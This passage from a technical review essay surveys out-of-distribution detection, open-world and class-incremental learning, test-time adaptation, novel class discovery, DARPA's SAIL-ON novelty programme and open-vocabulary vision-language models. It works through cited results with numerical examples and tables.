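| Aircraft | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

If the scores of known and new birds follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.79 means that a threshold accepting 95% of the known birds also accepts about 69% of the hard new ones.

Outlier exposure lowered the AUC on all three specialised collections. On small benchmarks, it had raised the average AUC from 0.94 to 0.99 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 when the new inputs came from unrelated datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute most of that success to the outside pictures resembling the test pictures. The resemblance was weaker on the larger datasets, where using 15 million varied web images as the outside pictures gave even worse results than using the photographs of places. The near-perfect scores are therefore poor evidence of how the method would handle a new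 class that nobody anticipated.

### Uncertain, unfamiliar and new

Detectors usually measure either how unsure the classifier is or how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither quantity shows whether an input belongs to a new class, and that better scoring formulas cannot fix this.

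A network's features may not distinguish a new class from the known ones, because the network learns only what helps it separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features, and a detector based on feature distance had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The raw scores and probabilities are computed from the same features, so they can't recover the difference.

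To test how much information larger networks' features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate known from new classes, using labeled features from both. Real detectors don't have labels for new classes, so they treat this classifier's remaining error as a floor for every method that uses those features. For the largest network they tested, pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, the error was still over 5% on new classes similar to ImageNet's. A nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't, so this error may not be irreducible. The best existing detectors still did considerably worse than the linear classifier.

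Much of that difference comes from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a particular set of new inputs, the AUC of a distance-based detector rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what the new inputs will be.

A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign of a new class for two reasons. First, the classifier should also be uncertain when a picture contains several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup. When uncertainty was used to separate such ImageNet pictures from pictures of new classes, the AUC was only about 0.6. Second, the classifier can be confident about something new. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of known inputs also accepted, on average, more than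 60% of new ones.

More data from the known classes doesn't solve this. Some detectors use several trained networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. With more training data, the networks agree more, even about inputs from new classes. Li and colleagues found that a related method, which estimates uncertainty in a network's weights, got worse at detection as the training set grew.

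An extra class for "other" inputs works only if its examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It rejected bottles and cans but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Another method models the probability of the input itself and rejects improbable inputs. Li and colleagues give a simple case in which this also goes wrong. Known inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and new ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the known inputs scores inputs by their distance from 0, so a known input at −2 gets the same score as a new one at 2. Its AUC is 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the known inputs far to the left treats inputs as less probable the further right they lie, which gives an AUC of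 0.92. If the new inputs were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUC would be 0.08 and the correct model's still 0.86. Which model detects new inputs better therefore depends on where those inputs lie, as in the two worlds above.

The argument shows that these detectors can't be trusted in general, but what they measure can still be useful when it correlates with whether a class is new. For example, an AUC of 0.94 for easy new cars is far better than guessing. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes, which makes a network more likely to learn the differences that may distinguish a later new class.

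### A coyote in fog or a wolf?

A deployed system usually has to reject new classes and also accept known ones in an unfamiliar form. A single familiarity score may not allow both. Suppose a system trained on coyotes but not wolves gives a clear picture of a coyote a score of 10, a clear picture of a wolf 7 and a picture of a coyote in fog 5. Any threshold that rejects the wolf also rejects the coyote in fog.

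The results of Wang and colleagues show the same conflict on real data. They gave the ImageNet network artistic renditions of its own classes, such as paintings and cartoons. The highest raw score separated these from ordinary photographs with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for easy new classes and 0.75 for hard ones. By this measure, a painting of a known animal therefore tends to appear less familiar than a photograph of an animal the network has never learned. Rejecting the painting does no harm if the network would have mislabelled it, but it is an error to a user who wants the network to handle paintings.

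Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at classifying shifted ones, and vice versa. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks for new classes but cut accuracy on shifted pictures of known classes by more than 10%. The network had learned to give low confidence to many kinds of unfamiliar pictures, including the shifted ones. Conversely, engineers often train networks to ignore changes in lighting, position and style, which makes shifted inputs harder to detect.

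Benchmarks do not always separate the two aims. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the model also accepted over 95% of pairs from SNLI, another collection, which they count as a failure of detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so if the model labels those pairs correctly, most users would want it to accept them.

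### Adapting while new classes arrive

Test-time adaptation makes the conflict worse, because it usually works by lowering the entropy of the predictions. With two classes, let s be the difference between their raw scores and p the probability of the leading class. The entropy H then changes with s at the rate

dH/ds = −s p(1 − p)

This is negative whenever s is positive, so a step that lowers the entropy widens the lead of whichever class is ahead. The formula doesn't depend on whether either label is right. If the network gives a wolf a 60% probability of being a coyote, adaptation pushes that probability up. The step also changes settings that the network uses for every input, so adapting to the wolf can affect how the network classifies real coyotes and deer.

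*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on heavily distorted CIFAR-10 pictures mixed with an equal number of similarly distorted pictures of house numbers, which were the new class. A harder test held back a fifth of the classes in CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative CIFAR-100 as new. The table lists the first half of TENT, recomputing means and standard deviations, as a separate method. UniEnt is an earlier method for streams with new classes, and UAPA is the paper's own method.

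| Method | Accuracy on known classes, house-number test | AUC, house numbers | AUC, held-back classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Recomputing means and standard deviations only | 84.2% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| TENT | 79.1% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| UniEnt | 84.3% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| UAPA | 84.5% | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Recomputing the means and standard deviations improved both accuracy and detection in the house-number test. Adding entropy minimisation made the network worse than the unadapted one.

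UAPA tries to separate known from new inputs before adapting. It represents each class by a prototype, taken from the classifier's own weights, and gives each input the score

λ × (1 − highest similarity to a prototype) + (1 − λ) × uncertainty

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. With λ = 0.9, an input with a similarity of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.50, and one with a similarity of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.9 scores 0.81. If the threshold is 0.65, UAPA treats the first as known and the second as new. It then lowers the entropy of predictions for inputs it takes to be known and raises it for the others. A second set of prototypes follows the known classes as their appearance changes, and UAPA pulls the features of apparently known inputs towards these prototypes and pushes the rest away.

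When the threshold was set to accept 95% of known inputs in the house-number test, UAPA also accepted 14% of new-class inputs, and TENT accepted 96%. In the harder test, UAPA accepted 88% of new-class inputs, and its AUC was only 0.02 higher than that of recomputing just the means and standard deviations. Most of UAPA's success therefore depends on the new class looking very different from the known ones. UAPA also needs a suitable threshold, and on a larger benchmark Hu and colleagues used 0.65 for one network and 0.9 for another. An engineer with no labelled examples of new classes would have little basis for choosing the threshold.

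*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed threshold. Its method, ReNC, measures how similar each input is to the nearest prototype, then splits every batch into two groups so that the similarity scores within each group are as close together as possible. It adapts only to the group closer to the prototypes, and gradually moves the prototypes to fit that group. But the split always produces two groups, so a batch with no new classes would still have some known inputs rejected.

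In tests of ReNC, half the inputs were new, and a known input counted as correct only if the system both accepted it and labelled it correctly. When the known inputs were distorted ImageNet pictures and the new ones were house numbers, ReNC raised accuracy on known classes from 12% to 37% and the share of new inputs rejected from 82% to 98%, compared with the same filter without adaptation. When the known inputs were distorted CIFAR-100 pictures and the new ones were again house numbers, accuracy on known classes rose from 26% to 41%, but the share of new inputs rejected fell from 92% to 78%.

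Lin and colleagues summarise each pair of figures by their harmonic mean, which is low if either figure is low. For CIFAR-100, the harmonic mean rose from 41% to 54%, but the share of all inputs handled correctly hardly changed, from 59.0% to 59.6%. When the new inputs were ordinary objects from TinyImageNet instead of house numbers, that share fell from 56.4% to 54.1%, although the harmonic mean still rose. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common new classes are and which error does more harm.

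The ranking of methods also depends on the test. UniEnt clearly beat TENT in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but when Lin and colleagues gave TENT their own filter for new inputs, UniEnt did worse than TENT on nearly all their benchmarks. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li, 2026) compared UniEnt with three other methods on distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. All four struggled to classify known classes accurately while also detecting new ones, and their filters let some new inputs into the adaptation.

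## How does a system learn the new classes it finds?

Even a perfect detector of new classes only produces a set of rejected inputs. If wolves have moved into an area for good, the ecologists there will want their classifier to start recognising them. In Bendale and Boult's open-world recognition, people label the rejected inputs, the system adds a recogniser for each new class, and the process repeats. Each added recogniser has to limit its own open space risk. Otherwise, a class learned later could take up all the space the system had kept free for unknowns.

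Mistakes in rejecting inputs affect the later steps. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show wolves, and the detector has the 20% error rates of Dietterich's insect classifier. It rejects 80 wolves and 180 familiar animals, so more than two-thirds of the rejected pictures are mistakes. A person can sort them out, but has to look through 260 pictures to find the 80 wolves. An algorithm that labels the rejected pictures by itself might mistake the blurred coyotes for a new class.

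### An early test on ImageNet

Bendale and Boult's Nearest Non-Outlier scores inputs by their distance from class means, so adding a class only requires averaging its labelled examples and storing the result, which takes almost no time. But learning the transformation that the method applies before measuring distance took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200, so Bendale and Boult did it once, on the initial classes, and then left the transformation fixed.

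The largest experiment started with 200 ImageNet classes and added 100 at a time until the system knew 500. The test then used pictures from those 500 classes and from 500 others. Nearest Non-Outlier was almost 74% more accurate than the baseline, an ordinary nearest-mean classifier. It did about as well on this mixed test as the baseline did on known classes alone.

The baseline was easy to beat because it can't reject anything, so it gets every picture from the 500 unknown classes wrong. If it recognised 20% of the pictures from known classes, for example, its accuracy on an even mix of known and unknown classes would be 10%. A 74% improvement would raise that to only 17.4%, while a system that rejected every picture would score 50%.

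The experiment also left out the hardest parts of the loop. The features were hand-designed descriptions of local image patterns, and the transformation applied to them was learned from the first 200 classes and reused for later ones. The images for each added class came from ImageNet's labelled training set, not from images the system had rejected, so rejection errors could not reach the training data and nobody had to label a mix of rejected images.

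### Labels from people or from clusters

Bendale and Boult wanted to eventually automate the labelling. An algorithm could do part of this by grouping the rejected inputs. *Novel Class Discovery* (Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that start with labelled examples of known classes and unlabelled examples of new ones, and sort the unlabelled examples into classes.

Ordinary clustering, which puts similar inputs together, is sometimes enough. Several such methods sort handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. On more complex pictures, they may find real but useless groups. For instance, an algorithm sensitive to colour might put red birds with red flowers and blue birds with blue fish.

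The known classes can show the algorithm which similarities matter. One early approach works in three steps:

1. Train a network on pairs of labelled pictures to judge whether both show the same class.
2. Apply it to every pair of unlabelled pictures.
3. Train a classifier with one output per new class to agree with those judgements.

For the third step, the probability that pictures i and j belong to the same class is

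p(same) = Σ pᵢ(c) pⱼ(c)

summed over the new classes c. If there are two new classes and the classifier gives one picture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.8 and 0.2, p(same) is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If the first network judged that the pictures show different classes, training pushes this number down.

Using known classes to discover new ones only works if the two have enough in common. An algorithm separating new animal species should benefit from knowing other animals, but not from knowing cars. Troisemaine and colleagues describe experiments in which known classes that had little in common with the new ones could even make discovery worse.

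All the methods in the survey take the number of new classes as given, although some of them can estimate it. A common way to estimate it is the silhouette score, which compares an example's average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Suppose eight rejected pictures have a single feature, with values of 0, 0.3, 1, 1.3, 10, 10.3, 11 and 11.3. Splitting them into two clusters of four gives an average silhouette of 0.92, and splitting them into four pairs gives 0.69. Two clusters score higher, which is the right result if the user wants to separate wolves from foxes, but the wrong one if the pairs are four species that the user needs to tell apart. The pictures are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the pictures can determine which grouping the user needs. Kim, Xiao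 and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Open-World Continual Learning* that whether a new dog should be labelled "dog" or by its breed depends on the application.

Novel class discovery also usually assumes that the unlabelled pile contains only new classes. The pile in the wolf example breaks that assumption because it includes 180 familiar animals. Generalised category discovery, a harder version of the task, allows the pile to contain both known and new classes.

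*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija et al., 2020) adds a "novelty manager" to deal with doubtful rejects. The manager holds rejected inputs in a buffer until there are enough to cluster, then checks the quality of each cluster. Good clusters become classes, with the cluster number as the label. The manager returns the others to the buffer or discards them. On ImageNet-scale tests, systems with this kind of management did significantly better than simple combinations of a detector, a clustering method and an incremental learner. The resulting classes have no names, which may be enough for a robot that only has to recognise objects it has seen before, but an ecologist would still have to identify cluster 7 as wolves.

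### Adding classes without losing the old ones

Once the new examples have labels, class-incremental learning adds their classes to the classifier. Nearest Non-Outlier does this safely because storing a new class mean doesn't change the earlier ones, but its features never improve. A neural network can learn new features, but its old and new classes share weights. Training it on wolves changes the weights it used for coyotes, which can make its accuracy on coyotes fall sharply, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

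Retraining on all the data would prevent it, but the old data may be too large to keep or too private to store. Kim and colleagues describe four families of remedies:

- Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier classes, or changes to the features and outputs the network used to produce.
- Replay keeps a small number of old examples and mixes them into later training.
- Generative methods train a second network to produce artificial examples of the old classes. This network must not forget either.
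- Parameter isolation reserves part of the network for each group of classes.

HAT ("hard attention to the task"), an example of parameter isolation, learns which units each group of classes needs. When the network learns a later group, HAT blocks changes to any weight that connects two units reserved by earlier groups. This almost eliminates forgetting within each group, but the free units eventually run out, so engineers may have to enlarge the network. HAT also needs a group label for each input to select the right units. In real use nobody supplies that label, because identifying a picture's group, such as "wolves and foxes", is already much of the classification task.

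### Why learning new classes depends on detection

Kim and colleagues turn this difficulty into a theorem about every class-incremental learner. Suppose the system learned coyotes and deer as its first group, and wolves and foxes as its second. The probability it gives to a class has two factors:

P(class ∣ x) = P(class ∣ x, its group) × P(its group ∣ x)

Suppose a system gives a picture of a wolf a 60% probability of belonging to the second group, and a 90% probability of being a wolf if it belongs to that group. The probability of "wolf" is then 54%. Kim and colleagues measure error by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the two errors add up. Choosing the group contributes 0.51 and choosing the class within it contributes 0.11, so most of the total error of 0.62 comes from choosing the group.

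Neither factor can exceed 1, so each is at least as large as their product. A system that gives "wolf" 54% must therefore give the second group at least 54%, which leaves at most 46% for the first. In effect, the system contains an OOD detector for each group that treats members of the other groups as out-of-distribution, whether or not anyone designed it to. The classifier must be poor if these detectors are poor, and it will be good if both the detectors and the classification within each group are good.

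The kind of detection in the theorem only has to separate classes the system has already learned. A classifier could do that perfectly and still label a tiger, a class it hasn't learned, as a coyote. To handle new classes, Kim and colleagues add an extra group for "none of these". If the detectors for two groups give a picture scores of 0.2 and 0.3, "none" gets a score of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Dividing this by the sum of the three scores, 1.06, gives a 53% probability that the picture is new. The theorem establishes what good detectors would achieve, but the limits described in the previous section still apply to building them.

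Kim and colleagues tested the link between detection and accuracy on CIFAR-100, divided into ten groups of ten classes. They applied ODIN, a technique that adjusts a trained network's inputs and outputs to improve detection, to 13 learners. ODIN raised the AUC of some learners and lowered that of others, and accuracy moved in the same direction as AUC in 12 of the 13. For example, the AUC of DER++, a replay method, rose from 0.860 to 0.882, and its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 55.3%.

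A stronger detection method, CSI, made a much bigger difference. HAT had an AUC of 0.845 and an accuracy of 63.3% with CSI, compared with 0.778 and 41.2% with ODIN. HAT with CSI also beat DER++, which replayed stored pictures from a set of 2,000, while HAT stored none. But CSI replaces the whole training procedure for each group, using rotated copies of the pictures and averaged predictions, so it may also have improved classification within groups. The gains were small in the ODIN test, which isolates the effect of detection better.

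### Who starts the learning?

Kim and colleagues gave their systems a labelled training set for every new group. *AI Autonomy* proposes a self-initiated version of open-world learning, in which the system creates its own learning tasks, gathers the labels and updates itself during use.

Their main example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When it sees a face it doesn't recognise, it welcomes the guest and asks for a name. If the guest answers "David", the robot takes some pictures of him, labels them with his name and learns to recognise him. This case is unusually easy because there is only one new class at a time and the guest can supply the label, unlike a wolf photographed by a camera trap.

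The hotel robot must do more than detect that something is new, because a stranger may be a courier and an unfamiliar object may be a dog. *AI Autonomy* therefore adds two steps between detecting a novelty and learning it. The system first characterises the novelty by describing it in terms of what it has already learned, then chooses a response that fits the description. The robot greets a new person with luggage, ignores one without luggage, who is irrelevant to its job, and calls a member of staff if it finds an animal.

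The system only has to describe a new object in enough detail to choose a response. When something strange appears on the road, a self-driving car has few options, such as slowing, stopping or swerving, so it mainly needs to know whether the object is moving, in which direction and how fast. If the car can't tell, *AI Autonomy* recommends a low-risk default, which for a car is to slow down or stop. Uber's software in Tempe did nearly the opposite when it treated objects labelled "other" as stationary.

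The system may also have to learn new responses. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar black patch could ask its passenger, who might say that it is tar, or copy the car in front if that car drives over it safely. Trial and error is dangerous because a car can't undo a crash. The system should also be more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. A car that misjudges an object may kill someone, whereas a hotel robot that greets a regular guest as a stranger may get the hotel a bad review.

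The hotel robot is a thought experiment, but the researchers who proposed it also built a chatbot, CML ("Command Matching and Learning"), that follows the same steps. CML turns typed commands into actions by matching them with stored examples such as "switch off the light in X1", where X1 stands for a room. If a user types "turn off the light in the kitchen" and no example matches, CML finds the closest known commands and offers a short list, such as switching the light off, switching it on or changing its colour. The user picks the first option, and CML stores "turn off the light in X1" as another example of that action. It then recognises the phrase from any user.

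CML asks few questions to limit the risk of annoying users. If it has no good guess, it asks the user to rephrase instead of listing random options. It forgets almost nothing because it stores sentences and matches them rather than retraining a network. It is therefore weak evidence that a neural network could learn new classes the same way. If a user picks the wrong option, CML could learn the mistake and apply it to everyone else.

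A system gets few examples from conversation, but most class-incremental methods need many. *AI Autonomy* lists learning from a handful of examples as an unsolved problem, and Kim and colleagues leave it to future work for the same reason.

### Two tests from 2026

Costache, Dragomir and colleagues (2026), in *MOSLD-Bench*, tested a loop without human labels on about 960,000 texts, mostly news, in 12 languages. In each language, a small language model first learns four topics from labelled texts. New topics then arrive in three stages, until there are between 10 and 14. At every stage the system

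1. flags the 15% of texts whose raw scores suggest the least familiarity,
2. clusters them, using the silhouette score to choose between two and eight clusters,
3. finds the ten most distinctive words in each cluster, and
4. keeps the 40% of texts closest to those words, labels them with their cluster and retrains the model.

The system may reuse all its old training data, which removes the main cause of forgetting. To score it, the researchers pair each cluster with the true topic whose name best fits the cluster's keywords. The results below are for the simpler of the system's two versions. The last two columns give accuracy on the four original topics at the third stage, first for the model updated through the loop and then for a model left unchanged after its first training.

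| Language | New topics, stage 1 | New topics, stage 2 | New topics, stage 3 | Original topics, with the loop | Original topics, unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 85.9% | 47.6% | 29.3% | 92.1% | 96.7% |
| English | 45.5% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| Japanese | 7.5% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 78.1% | 93.6% |
| Romanian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 96.7% |

The first French stage shows that the loop can work. About 65% of the texts there had new topics, so flagging 15% missed most of them. After retraining on the few hundred texts that remained after step 4, the model still labeled 86% of the new-topic texts correctly. But that accuracy fell to 29% as more topics arrived, and the same procedure found almost nothing in Romanian. In Turkish, the updated model was less accurate overall than the unchanged one at all three stages. An operator with no labels for the new topics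 could not have told which of these cases applied.

Accuracy on the original topics also dropped, by 15 points in Japanese, even though the old data were still available. Accuracy on old classes can therefore fall without forgetting in the usual sense, because each new class adds another wrong answer that the model can choose.

Human labels make the problem easier, but they don't solve it. Pham, Le and Le (2026), in *Towards Open World Sound Event Detection*, built a system that finds sounds in a recording, marks when each starts and stops, and names it. They used a collection of city sounds with ten classes, which the system learned in three groups:

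- air conditioner, idling engine and jackhammer
- street music, barking dog and children playing
- car horn, drilling, gunshot and siren

The network scores whether a stretch of sound contains an event separately from which class the event belongs to. It can then label a sound "unknown" if it seems to be an event but fits no known class.

After learning the first group, the system had an F1 score of 48.4 on those classes and found 28.6% of the events from the other seven. After it learned the second group, its score on the first fell to 23.5, even though it kept at least 200 examples of each class for replay. The other open-world methods in the comparison forgot slightly more. After all three groups, its overall score was 24.1. The same basic network scored 37.0 in a separate test where it learned all ten classes at once, so learning them in sequence seems to have reduced performance by about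 a third.

The system forgot much less on a second collection, of household sounds, where its score on the first group fell only from 32.5 to 30.4 after it learned the next one. But it found only 18.3% of the unknown events in that collection at first, and 14.0% after learning the second group.

These detection figures also make the system look better than it is. The collections don't label every unknown event, so Pham and colleagues count how many of the labelled ones the system finds but not how many false alarms it raises. Letting the network propose 30 events per recording instead of 18 raised the share of unknown city sounds it found from 28.6% to 36.2%, but some of that gain may come from guessing more often. As in the ImageNet experiment, the dataset supplied the labels for each new group, whether or not the system had detected those sounds.

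### When the novelty is not a class

Sometimes everything in view belongs to a known class and the world has still changed. In chess, a player who recognises every piece will lose quickly if nobody mentions that the rules are different. From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme on such changes called SAIL-ON ("Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty"). Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe its eight types of novelty, with an example of each from chess:

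| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | the board has more columns |
| Agents | the opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | the opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | a piece that captures another also disappears |
| Environment | every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | a player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
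| Events | captured pieces return after a delay |

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss most of these. After a capture under the changed rule, the board still looks like an ordinary chess position, but it isn't the position the player expected. This resembles concept drift, because the same move in the same situation now leads to a different result. Several SAIL-ON systems therefore predicted the results of their actions and treated a failed prediction as a sign of novelty. One, HYDRA, then searched for a change to its model of the world that would explain its observations.

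Researchers who design both a system and its tests can hardly surprise it, so DARPA separated the two jobs. Six teams invented novelties and ten others built the systems, without knowing what was coming. The tests used games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, as well as image and activity recognition. In each trial, a novelty appeared at an unannounced point, and the evaluators compared the system with a strong baseline that had no means of adapting. Two of the measures were

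reaction = (system's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before it)

advantage = (system's performance after) / (system's performance after + baseline's performance after)

If the baseline won 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, and the system won 60% after it, the reaction score is 0.75 and the advantage is 0.67. The advantage can be high even when the system fails, since a system that wins 6% of its games when the baseline wins 3% also gets 0.67.

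Some of the programme's lessons don't fit the sequence of detecting, characterising and responding. Holder and colleagues report that a system's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some systems performed almost as well as before because their way of playing never relied on the detail that had changed. Characterising a novelty did not significantly help systems adapt to it either. *AI Autonomy*, however, holds that a system must characterise a novelty before it can choose a response. The two views may be compatible, because a player in a game can try a move and see what happens, whereas a car that meets an unknown object has to get its first response right.

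A system that plays a game sees the result of every move, so it can experiment and learn from its mistakes. An image classifier that labels a wolf as a coyote gets no such feedback, and Holder and colleagues note that it has to request labels. They also found no reliable way to predict how hard a novelty would be, partly because the difficulty depends on the system. In a later set of physics puzzles based on Angry Birds, people still adapted better than any of the AI systems tested.

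## Do large pretrained models escape the closed world?

The systems in the previous section had to learn each new class from examples. The training data of a model pretrained on much of the web almost certainly includes wolves already, so an ecologist who wants the model to recognise them may only have to type "wolf". If that data covers nearly everything, one could argue that hardly any class is new to the model.

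### Class names as text

CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from the embeddings of other captions.

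To make a classifier, the user types a list of class names. The text network embeds each name, usually inside a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", and the image network embeds the picture. The classifier picks the name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To change the classes, you only have to edit the list. Researchers call this open-vocabulary recognition, a form of zero-shot learning. It works well on common objects. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), SigLIP 2, a newer model of this type, classified 84% of pictures from 625 ImageNet classes correctly, compared with 90% for the best network trained on ImageNet's own labels. Multimodal language models don't need the list. They take a picture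 with a question and write an answer.

### The list closes the world again

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) that models like CLIP still make the closed-world assumption that the right answer is on the user's list.

Suppose the list contains only "coyote" and "deer", and a picture of a wolf has a similarity of 0.28 to "coyote" and 0.20 to "deer". CLIP multiplies similarities by a learned constant of about 100 before applying softmax, so the odds in favour of "coyote" are e^(28 − 20), or about 3,000 to 1. If the user adds "wolf" and its similarity is 0.31, "wolf" gets a probability of 95%. The model could already recognise wolves, but it gave nearly all the probability to a wrong label because the right one wasn't on the list.

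Miller and colleagues tested six such classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Each model classified every picture twice, first with all 1,000 class names available and then with the correct name removed, so that every answer counted as an error. They then tested whether the models' confidence could separate the correct answers in the first round from the errors in the second. When they set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of the correct answers, 42% to 54% of all accepted answers were errors, even with the best confidence measure for each model. I calculate from their counts that 53% to 69% of the second-round answers passed the threshold.

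These error shares depend on the test's even mix of pictures with and without a correct name on the list. If only one picture in 100 had no correct name on the list, fewer than 1% of the best model's accepted answers would be errors of this kind. The test also counts some correct answers as errors. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 625 classes and found that 38% of the pictures had more than one correct label. If a picture shows a person in sunglasses and a T-shirt, "T-shirt" is still correct after "sunglasses" is removed from the list.

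Softmax scores separated correct answers from errors better than raw similarity did. For CLIP, the AUC was 0.80 with softmax and 0.72 with raw similarity. This conflicts with the theory of open space risk, which favours scores that, like raw similarity, aren't normalised over the known classes. Softmax may do better because a picture's similarity to any text also depends on things like the picture's style, and comparing labels cancels part of that effect.

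Extending the list to every noun may not help, because each added name could outscore the right one. In the wolf example, "jackal" would win with a similarity of 0.32. When Miller and colleagues added related classes from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, both accuracy and the detection of errors got worse.

They also tried adding nonsense words such as "braxl" to the class names and rejecting any picture that matched one best. With 2,500 of these words, the ImageBind model gave a real class name to 46% of the pictures whose correct name was missing, down from 100%. But its accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. At the 95% setting, models that also locate objects did worse than the classifiers, and at best about one in five of their accepted detections was correct.

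These results are for models from 2021 to 2023, and newer models may separate the two cases better. Better training won't remove the dependence on the list, though, because it comes from how the user sets up the task.

### Naming objects without a list

In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025) asked 13 multimodal models "What type of object is in this image?" about pictures from ten datasets and let them answer freely instead of choosing from a list of classes.

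Free answers are difficult to score because a correct answer can differ from the label, as "sofa" does from "couch". One of the four measures used a small language model to judge each answer. It accepted 76.7% of one model's answers about cars and aircraft, although none of them contained the exact label. The label might be a car's make, model and year, and "car" would be a true but less specific answer. Another measure, concept similarity, compares the meaning of the label with the closest part of the answer, on a scale up to 100. The table gives the best score of any multimodal model, next to CLIP's score when it had the list of classes.

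| Pictures | Best multimodal model, no list | CLIP, with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Common objects and places | 76.0 | 91.5 |
| Textures, actions and satellite images | 54.4 | 73.6 |
| Flowers, food and pets | 63.4 | 89.6 |
| Car and aircraft models | 62.3 | 73.6 |

The scores make many of the mistakes look more serious than they were. Between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, matched something else in the picture. Telling the models to "be specific" made them worse, but asking "What type of flower is in this image?" turned an average of 12.5% of the responses from generic to specific. That question works partly because it limits the answer to flowers, which brings the task closer to a closed world.

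Kisel and colleagues compared the two set-ups on 31,250 ImageNet pictures, using their corrected labels. The prompt either listed all 1,000 class names or gave no list. The last two columns show how often a model that had the list gave an answer that wasn't on it.

| Model | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without it | Off-list answers, all pictures | Off-list answers when no listed name fits |
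|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 77.6% | 5.3% | 16.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4% | 68.2% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4% | 76.7% | 10.5% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8% | 70.6% | 26.8% | 42.5% |

Two models did better with the list and two did worse. All four gave answers outside the list more often when it didn't contain the right one, which is a weak form of rejection. GPT-4o still chose a listed name for 84% of those pictures, but the prompt had instructed it to, so this doesn't show that it failed to detect that the right name was missing.

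Scores for answers given without a list of classes still depend on one, because Kisel and colleagues grade each free answer by finding the ImageNet class name whose embedding is closest to it. GPT-4o labeled one picture "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class, while the human annotators had labeled it "albatross", which is. Because this method always picks the nearest listed name, it can't give a model credit for naming something outside the list.

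The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do. The figures also measure something narrower than open-world learning. Conti and colleagues point out that they use "open-world" to mean only that the model's output is unconstrained, which differs from Bendale and Boult's definition. For example, a model that writes "wolf" without being given a list of labels is still using a class it learned in training.

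### What counts as new?

Anyone can check whether a class is missing from the training labels of a ten-species classifier, but outsiders can't do this for a model trained on billions of web pages when its developer doesn't publish the training data. When a model learns from captions, it is also unclear what counts as a label.

The same problem makes data shift harder to handle. Users of a commercial model have no samples from its training distribution, so they can't use importance weighting. They can still measure its accuracy on their own data, but they can't tell whether the model fails because the data shifted or because the task was always hard.

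In practice, "new" has come to mean several things. For Miller and colleagues, a class is new if it is missing from the user's list. A class can also be new because the model saw too few examples to learn it, which makes novelty a matter of degree. In 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues counted how often concepts appeared in several public pretraining datasets. They found that CLIP-like models' accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time its number of examples grew tenfold. Consistent with this, Teterwak and colleagues found that further-trained versions of CLIP do much worse on pictures that CLIP's original pretraining matched poorly.

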